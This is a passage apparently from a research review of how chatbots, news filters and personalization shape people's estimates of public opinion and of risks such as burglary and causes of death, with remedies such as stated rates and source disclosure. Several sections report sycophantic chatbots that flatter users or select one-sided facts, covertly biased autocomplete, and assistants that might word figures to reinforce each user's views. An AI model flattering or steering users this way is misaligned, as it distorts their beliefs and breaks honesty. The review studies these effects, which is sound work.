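Participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. These ratings depend on people's opinions of both themselves and the average person, so they could have risen only because people thought more highly of themselves. The ratings therefore do not show whether the chatbots changed people's beliefs about others.

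This result also suggests that flattery could sometimes reduce the own-view gap. A chatbot that calls a user's position unusually perceptive implies that few others hold it, which would lower the user's estimate of public support. Calling the position common sense is also sycophantic, but it implies that most people agree and would raise the estimate. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree both with a user who asks whether movies are getting longer and with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. Neither user would learn from the answer how many other people have noticed the same trend.

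Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users discount sycophantic advice. People might discount agreement without calling it bias, or they might discount it only on subjects such as a tax bill or a savings account, where they have no strong wish to be right.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a debated topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5. They randomly chose which side the assistant took and whether it behaved like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants found assistants that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the assistant's personality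 to the participant's had little or no such effect.

People who trust an assistant more because it agrees with them may also be more willing to believe its figures for public support. That could be harmful if the figures are slanted too. It could also help, since an assistant that agreed with a supporter of the congestion charge might more easily convince them that most people oppose it. Eder and colleagues measured people's impressions of the assistant and their own opinions, so neither possibility has been tested.

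Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But Eder and colleagues compared agreement with disagreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People seem to like an assistant that agrees with them, up to a point.

### Selected facts matter more than praise

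Assistants can favor users by praising them or by giving them information that supports their views, and the choice of information seems to influence attitudes and decisions more. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than agreement or flattery did.

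*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested the effects of slanted information and sycophancy separately. Participants used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favored or opposed the system, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both.

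The outcome measured was again people's own attitudes. Still, people who have barely heard of a policy probably know even less about how popular it is, so their estimates of public support should also be easy to influence. An assistant could do this without flattery, by quoting three enthusiastic mayors and no critics. Someone who had followed the debate for years would know of other opinions to weigh against those three.

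How an assistant presents a fact can also matter. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed beliefs, but were less likely to make people switch sides. A cautious sentence that cites a poll might therefore influence people's estimates of public opinion more than a flat statement that "everyone knows" what the country thinks.

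Wu and colleagues also found that a surprisingly large number of responses moved people away from the AI's position, often because people had misread it. If readers can misread whether an AI agrees with a single statement, they could easily misread a summary of what thousands of people think, and audits that examine only the text would miss this.

### Comparisons with search and effects over time

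Very few experiments compare an assistant with the tool that people would otherwise use. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with search engines in a study of 1,147 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

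Researching the statements with either tool increased participants' belief in the true ones and reduced their belief in the false ones by almost exactly the same amount. Participants' own political views also changed in much the same way. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, instead of 20. In a separate study with 1,711 people, GPT-4o's effect did not differ significantly when the researchers told it to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side.

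That seems to contradict Rathje and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Luettgau and colleagues asked people to research factual claims, and a chatbot has limited room to support a user's view when the facts are clear. Rathje and colleagues asked people for their opinions on issues such as gun control, where a chatbot can pick true facts that favor either side. A question such as "Does the public support the congestion charge?" falls between the two, because it has a factual answer but an assistant can often choose among several polls.

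The British result is reassuring about political knowledge, but participants did not estimate how many people held any view. The study also compared chatbots with search rather than with a feed, and that comparison is becoming dated. The chatbots in the study could not search the web, and search engines now include AI summaries, so the two tools are more alike than they were then.

Personalization has received even less attention. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people read fixed statements about a controversial topic or debated it with a chatbot, which in some cases had information about their personal background. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved more. Someone whose opponent keeps giving way in a debate might conclude that few people seriously defend the opposing view, but the study measured only opinions on the topic, not beliefs about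 what other people think.

*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over a longer period, and some of them used a chatbot with memory. By the end, participants overall found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and acceptance of sharing intimate information with them increased the most. But those whose chatbot had memory ended up slightly less accepting of advice and care from chatbots than the control group. Participants gave their own views of what is acceptable, not estimates of how many other people find it acceptable.

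A personalized system can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants rated whether a statement about a topic such as immigration or inflation was true. They then saw three other ratings with explanations and could revise their own. In the control group, all three came from other participants, while for everyone else, one came from a chatbot that tailored its explanation to the reader. The chatbot made beliefs more accurate, but the researchers had set it up to give the correct answer every time, which gave it a large advantage over a real assistant.

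## How filtered information affects estimates of how often things happen

Official statistics often provide the true figure for events such as burglaries, illnesses and accidents, so researchers can measure how wrong people's estimates are. But the main experiments predate AI chatbots, so any conclusion about assistants has to be inferred from how people handle other sources of information.

### How people judge causes of death

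Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, picked which of two causes killed more people in the United States and said how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37% of the students chose lightning. The League members were probably better informed than most people, yet they picked the right cause in only 77% of pairs on average, compared with 71% for the students.

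In another experiment, the researchers told 39 students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each of the other causes. The students overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, with the change coming at around 800 deaths a year. Botulism killed about 2 people a year, and the typical estimate was 379. Heart disease killed 738,000, and the typical estimate was 25,900. These typical estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

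The students also gave very different estimates for causes that killed similar numbers of people. To find out whether news coverage might explain this, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper over 184 days in 1975.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
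| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 15 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 94 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 47 |

In each of these pairs, the cause with more coverage got the higher estimate. The students still guessed less than half the true number of homicides, so this finding does not show that people overestimate murder, although it is often summarized that way. They overestimated homicide only relative to causes that were about as common, such as falls. The newspaper also reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, even though suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed almost 39,000 people a year.

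People did better when they judged something they encounter all the time. Another 111 students were given pairs of words, such as "the" and "cork", and compared how often each word appears in print. The correlation between their answers and the true ratios was 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the students who judged causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people see far more text than deaths, and that the deaths they hear about are a biased selection.

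### Whether biased news leads to biased estimates

The study became a standard example of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If news reports make homicides easier to remember than falls, people should think homicides are more common. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this explanation on the three datasets that included both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage, which came from the 1978 study, a German study from 2005 and a Swiss study from 2012.

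Pachur ranked causes of death by actual frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. He then compared dramatic causes, such as homicide and floods, with undramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma. Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three datasets, but they did so in people's estimates only in the 1978 data. Together, the three sets of estimates were about seven times as likely if drama made no difference as if it did.

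This seriously challenges the usual account but does not rule out a small effect. When Pachur added eight datasets that had estimates but no measure of coverage, the overall result was inconclusive. Ranks also don't reflect errors that leave the order unchanged, so someone who guessed ten times the true number of deaths for every cause would still rank the causes perfectly.

The coverage data are also old. The newest figures in Pachur's recent analysis come from the 2012 study, which asked participants how many cases they remembered from news and entertainment. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about today's feeds, which can show one person far more crime than another.

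Pachur found that people's estimates were much more closely related to the deaths they recalled among their own family, friends and acquaintances than to media coverage. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, had compared these sources more directly. They asked German students which of two causes of death, two types of cancer or two infectious diseases was more common, then tested whether the cases students could recall from their own circles predicted these choices better than general familiarity did. They measured familiarity by how often a term appeared in a newspaper archive of 1.2 billion words and, in a second study, by how quickly students recognized it.

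Across 736 pairs, predictions based on people's own circles missed the share of students choosing each option by about 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for predictions based on familiarity. Newspaper mentions predicted choices well only for cancers. The cases people recalled from their own circles also matched the true ranking more closely than newspaper mentions did, with correlations of 0.61 versus 0.44 for cancers and 0.43 versus 0.23 for infections.

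Another explanation fit the choices about equally well. People may keep a roughly accurate mental count of how common each risk is but make guesses that are too close to the average. That count could come from many sources, including the news, so the study does not show that people ignore media coverage.

People also often lack the personal experience to judge which of two things is more common. In the second study, students could recall more cases of one disease than of the other in only 24% of pairs. For the remaining pairs, they had to base their choice on something else, often because they knew nobody who had had either disease. As with the opinions of strangers, a feed or an assistant probably has the most influence when people have little experience of their own to use.

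Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones because of a bias in how they think. Random error can produce the same pattern, since it tends to make guesses too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones. For example, nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths, so any error about a cause that kills no one must be an overestimate. German students' median guess for deaths from fireworks was 30 a year, when the official figure was zero.

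The researchers checked this by sorting the causes by people's guesses instead of the true numbers, and the pattern reversed. Causes that people thought were very rare tended to be more common than they thought, and causes they thought were very common tended to be less common. Random error did not explain the whole pattern, but it probably explains much of it. So someone who overestimates deaths from botulism may simply not know the number, whatever their feed has shown them.

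### Learning from cases and from a stated rate

People can learn how often something happens from a series of cases or from a description that states the rate. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that how people learn the rate can change what they choose. The researchers gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small amounts of money. One choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points, which was worth slightly more on average (3.2 points).

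Half of the students read a description of the odds. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real. Of the students who read the odds, 48% chose the gamble, compared with 20% of those who pressed the buttons. The difference reversed when the choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Then 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

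Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people give a rare event too much weight when they read its probability and too little when they learn from cases. "Weight" means how much the event influences a choice, which the researchers inferred from what the students chose. Someone can correctly say that an event has a 10% chance and still act as though it were more likely.

Small samples explain much of the difference. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and 18 of the 25 who faced the first gamble never saw the 32 points. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option that pays a prize 10% of the time. About 392 will see the prize less than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more often. If they each report the share of their draws that paid the prize, their average estimate will be correct, but more of them will underestimate the chance than overestimate it.

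Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that this is almost the whole explanation. They had 46 students press the buttons and then estimate the probabilities. The estimates were typically within about 6 percentage points of the frequencies the students had seen. Like the people in Enke's number task, the students accurately described misleading samples. Fox and Hadar also reanalyzed the original choices using the outcomes each student had seen. Most of those choices were consistent with giving rare events too much weight, as people do when they choose from descriptions.

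A later review of more than 70,000 choices supports part of this argument. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the two ways of learning. But some difference remained when the samples closely matched the true odds, so learning from cases may also affect how people use what they know.

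Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how this could matter outside the laboratory. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterward. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen one. The parents may worry too much about seizures and the doctor too little, even if both know the correct rate.

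### What burglary alerts leave out

The students who pressed buttons saw the blanks as well as the prizes, but people who get news alerts hear about the homes that were burgled and not the ones that weren't. Suppose a city has 200 burglaries a month among 400,000 homes, a monthly rate of 1 in 2,000. If a service always sends a user the month's ten most interesting burglary stories, the user would get ten alerts whether the city had 20 burglaries that month or 2,000.

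In the filter formula, *k* is infinite. Every case that arrives is a burglary, whatever the true rate, so the user cannot work out that rate from the alerts alone. Someone who knew that the service covered one burglary in 20 could calculate that there were 200, but would still need the number of homes to calculate how likely a burglary is.

Personalization can also change the number of alerts about an event when the event is no more or less common than before. If a user opens every burglary story and the service responds by tripling its burglary alerts to 30 a month, burglary may seem to have tripled. The user might then compare those 30 alerts with a single flood warning and worry about the wrong risk, although the difference could reflect only what they clicked on.

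The user's own acquaintances provide better evidence, because the user also learns which homes were not burgled. Suppose the user knows people in 100 homes and would hear about any burglary there. If every home faces the true yearly risk of about 1 in 167, the expected number of burglaries among them is 0.6 a year. About 55% of such users would hear of none in a given year and might think burglary is rarer than it is. A user who heard of one might estimate the yearly rate at 1 in 100, which is too high.

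The button experiments apply fairly well to these acquaintances but not to the alerts. Most people will see no burglaries in a small random sample, so they may give the risk too little weight. A stream of alerts only about burglaries could easily lead them to give it too much.

### When an assistant replaces cases with a statement

An assistant could supply the denominator by writing, "About 1 in 2,000 homes in the city had a burglary last month." If the figure is right and the user believes it, their estimate will be more accurate than any they could work out from the alerts. They might still overreact, because the gambles suggest that people give small stated probabilities too much weight.

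That is an inference, because the students were choosing between gambles for small change, and the rare outcomes had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%, far above 1 in 2,000. The effect would also depend on what information the statement replaced. The statement might worry someone who had never heard of a local burglary but relieve someone who had read ten alerts.

The way an assistant words a rate could also affect how common an event seems. A burglary rate of 1 in 2,000 a month is the same as about 1 in 167 a year, or about a 6% chance of at least one burglary over ten years, but the ten-year figure may sound much more alarming. An assistant that adapts to its user could give the monthly figure to someone who seems relaxed about crime and the ten-year figure to someone who seems anxious, and so reinforce what each already thinks.

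Many summaries would not include a rate. For example, "Several burglaries were reported near you this week" gives no denominator, such as the number of homes nearby, and does not show whether some of the news stories behind it were about the same house.

Even an accurate figure can change people's estimates of events it does not describe. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that motor vehicle accidents cause 50,000 deaths a year, and told a second group, of 31 students, that electrocution causes 1,000. The second group gave lower estimates for most causes of death. Their typical estimate was 3,691 for homicide, compared with 8,441 in the first group, and 463 for tornadoes, compared with 688. The lower estimate was more accurate for tornadoes but less accurate for homicide. An assistant that quotes a single statistic could shift a user's estimates of other events in the same way.

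Leung and Urminsky's experiment with ChatGPT is closer to this situation than the older studies, but the researchers asked about future crime rates, so they could not compare readers' beliefs with a true figure. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a stream of burglary alerts and others an assistant's summary of the same stories, either with or without the number of homes, and then asking everyone how likely a burglary is.

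## What improves people's estimates

If a burglary alert includes the number of homes, the reader doesn't have to guess it. Researchers have tested the same remedy many times on beliefs about other people, mostly without AI.

### Telling people the true figure

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers, mostly from economics, about how people see others' opinions, characteristics and behavior. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, most respondents were right on only 20% of the questions.

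Many of the papers gave some participants accurate information about what others believe. In all but one of these papers, their guesses moved in the intended direction. Among studies where the true value was known, about 40% moved guesses at least halfway to it, and none made people overshoot.

Some of the smaller effects may come from how researchers measured them. Many studies compared the average guess of people who had the information with that of people who did not, so upward and downward corrections canceled out. Suppose again that 40% of the country supports the congestion charge, supporters guess 60% and opponents guess 20%. If everyone then accepts the true figure, each guess moves by 20 points, but the average moves only from 36% to 40%. Asking the same people before and after they see the information avoids this problem, but they may then repeat the number they have just read because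 they think the researchers want them to.

Changes in behavior are harder to fake, and Bursztyn and Yang compared them using a persuasion rate:

*f* = 100 × (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares who saw the information, and *y*₀ is the share who would have acted anyway. Suppose 20% of the control group signs a petition for the charge, and 28% of the treatment group signs after everyone in it reads the true figure. The rate is 100 × 0.08/0.80, or 10%, so reading the figure persuaded one in ten of the people who would not otherwise have signed.

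The rates in the review ranged from 0% to 50%. About a third were above 10%, and nearly all of those came from studies that measured behavior immediately. One study of beliefs about immigrants found 23% right after the correction, while a study of Italian voters that waited more than a week found 0.4%. The two studies covered very different subjects, so the delay may not explain the difference. Few researchers have measured both short-term and long-term effects, and Bursztyn and Yang could not tell whether people had forgotten the correction or still believed it but did not act on it.

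Correcting one guess also seems to do little to reduce projection in the next. Krueger and Clement showed some students the true percentage after every guess. Their own-view gap was 10.9 points, compared with 12.7 among students who received no help, a difference too small to rule out chance. Each percentage came too late to correct the guess it applied to and gave no information about the next statement. The students apparently learned only to make less extreme guesses, which reduced their error but not their projection. An assistant would therefore probably need to supply a figure for each question rather than rely on a few corrections to stop users from projecting.

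### Learning about the other party from a chatbot

Bursztyn and Yang found that people usually expect members of their own group to share their views, but often expect members of opposing groups to hold the opposite ones. A chatbot could correct mistaken beliefs about an opposing group by describing what its members think.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 500 Democrats and Republicans estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer the six questions about environmentally friendly shopping, talked for ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o playing such a person, and then estimated the answers again. Their estimates improved by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Democrats, who had been further off, improved by 0.71 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.22.

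The Republicans improved even though their average guess had been nearly right and their chatbot was more extreme than real Democrats. Individual Republicans could still have been far off in either direction, and the chatbot could have helped correct those errors. But this part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

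The chats also made people feel warmer toward the other party, and the researchers did test this effect in controlled experiments. Among 1,104 Democrats, those who talked with a Republican chatbot for five minutes ended up almost 10 points warmer on a 100-point scale than those who spent the time chatting about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1 point and no longer statistically significant in the planned analysis. The researchers did not check whether the more accurate guesses lasted any longer. In another experiment, 67% of people who had talked to the opposing party's chatbot chose a short conversation with a real opponent over three minutes of reflecting on their own death, compared with 61% of the control group.

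Other trials with chatbots have measured only participants' own positions. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked with chatbots that argued against their most polarized political views. Participants' positions became more moderate, but people can become more moderate and still misjudge how many others agree with them.

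### Showing where a figure comes from

Assistants could also make their ordinary answers about public opinion easier to interpret. Some ways to do this have experimental support, though often from tasks that did not involve an assistant, and others are only proposals.

| What the assistant would show | Mistake it could prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage instead of "most" | Misjudging the size of a majority | In Govers and colleagues' experiment, written summaries made divided threads look more balanced, but percentages increased conformity |
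| How many people answered and how the pollster chose them | Trusting a small or self-selected group | Proposal; Engelmann and Strobel's participants relied too heavily on a group they knew had only four members |
| Who is missing from the sample | Selection neglect | Enke's hint about missing numbers reduced neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, among people who knew the selection rule |
| One entry for each original poll, however many articles repeat it | Counting the same evidence twice | Enke and Zimmermann's control group saw the original estimates and came close to the right answer |
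| The pollster, date and exact question | Relying on an old or unsuitable poll | Proposal |
| The minority's main reasons | Thinking that opponents are few or strange | Proposal |

An answer about the congestion charge might then read: "In an online poll of 1,000 adults in May, before the government announced a price, 40% supported the charge, 50% opposed it and 10% were unsure. The poll missed people without internet access. Opponents mostly mentioned delivery costs and driving disabled relatives to appointments." The answer would link to the pollster's name and the exact question. Such an answer takes longer to read than "Opinion is divided", but Leung and Urminsky found that people considered broader answers just as useful as narrow ones.

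Numbers may not be the most effective part of such an answer. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, three of the five largest changes in belief came from stories, training or personal experience, although only six studies used these methods. This is weak evidence that stories work better than statistics, because the studies differed in many other ways. Still, it suggests that an assistant could pair a poll result with an account from someone who holds the view. The assistant would need to choose a typical account, because a vivid one can influence readers even when it is unrepresentative, as the story about a woman on welfare did.

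### Using personalization to make people more accurate

An assistant could use what it knows about its user to present a correct figure convincingly. The closest test is an experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* with 1,265 people, who took part in batches of 10 to 28. People in the treatment group saw responses from two other participants and one from a chatbot that was always right. The chatbot used each person's demographic details and personality scores to predict which news sources and style of argument they would prefer, then wrote its explanation using a collection of more than 70,000 articles.

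On a five-point scale, people who saw the chatbot's response moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (One of the paper's tables swaps these two figures.) No group saw correct answers without tailoring, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from personalization. A chatbot that tailored false answers equally well might have moved people away from the truth, and the researchers warn that someone could build one.

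The statements were about facts such as inflation, not about what other people believe. But the chatbot may also have influenced whose opinions participants saw. Participants chose three accounts to follow in each round, and 70% of the treatment group, who could follow the chatbot, did so at least once. The researchers report that the treatment group also followed more accurate human participants, whose ratings were 1.55 points from the truth on average, compared with 2.02 for those the control group followed.

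That comparison favors the treatment group because it leaves out the most accurate account each person followed. This was the chatbot for anyone who followed it, and the most accurate human they had chosen for people in the control group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three people who are 0, 2 and 4 points from the truth. Leaving out the best gives an average error of 3. Someone who followed the chatbot and two of the same three people, picked at random, would have an expected average error of 2 after leaving out the chatbot, without having chosen any better.

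If the chatbot did lead users to follow better-informed participants, those users would have seen fewer people who were wrong about inflation and might have overestimated how many people know the facts. A filter can help users learn about the world while showing them a less representative sample of what others believe.

### Warning users about bias

A warning costs a company less than changing the answers, but the evidence that warnings protect users is poor. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing, some with a writing assistant that suggested phrases in favor of testing. Afterward, the attitudes of those who had the assistant were nearly half a point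 closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about one of four topics. The AI autocomplete suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward, but neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

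The warnings were brief and general. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the researchers comparing them to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Users can't correct for a bias based on such a notice because it doesn't give the bias's direction or size. Krueger and Clement did tell students the direction, warning them that people usually guess too high when they agree with a statement and too low when they disagree. The students still had no way to know how far to adjust, and their mean error was 22.5 points, compared with 22.4 for students who weren't warned.

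A notice that also gave the size of the bias would let readers correct for it. But a company that knew the size could have the assistant report the corrected figure instead, much as pollsters give more weight to groups that their samples underrepresent. A more exact warning might not have helped the Cornell participants, because an opinion about the death penalty has no correct value for them to adjust toward. No one has tested whether such a warning would help people estimate public support.

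Some warnings make people resist an assistant, but they can also make people reject accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party, which reduced its persuasive effect by 23%. A stronger warning that also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party reduced the effect by 28%. Participants who read the stronger warning wrote and argued more.

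The two results may differ because people in a debate know that someone is trying to change their mind, while people writing an essay focus on their own words. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also named a political opponent, which gives people more reason to push back than a general notice does. A warning like theirs could lead users to dismiss an accurate poll quoted by an assistant.

Telling people how often a system is right also has limits. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an automated fact checker to be about 70% accurate, close to experts' assessment at the time. After it corrected false claims, their belief in those claims still depended heavily on their earlier position on the issue. The researchers interpret this as bias, but some of it could be reasonable. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim should still be 63% sure after a checker with 70% accuracy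 rates it false. Users also can't tell from an overall accuracy rate which answers are wrong.

### If the trusted figure is wrong

Any remedy that makes people rely more on an assistant's figures also makes its mistakes more harmful. The experiments that corrected people's beliefs mostly worked because participants accepted what researchers told them, and participants might have accepted a false figure just as readily.

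An inaccurate figure can do damage even when it reduces the average error. In the congestion charge example, actual support is 40%, but supporters guess 60% and opponents guess 20%, so the mean error is 20 points. If an assistant tells everyone that support is 55% and they believe it, the mean error falls to 15 points. But opponents, who make up 60% of the country, now think they are in the minority. They previously knew they were the majority, so the assistant has created pluralistic ignorance.

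A link to the poll would protect users from errors better than a second assistant's answer would. Even if few users open the link, one journalist who notices an error can publicize it. This works best when every user gets the same figure. If an assistant gives different figures to different people, a journalist who asks once may get the correct one, and would have to pose as users of many kinds to find the error.
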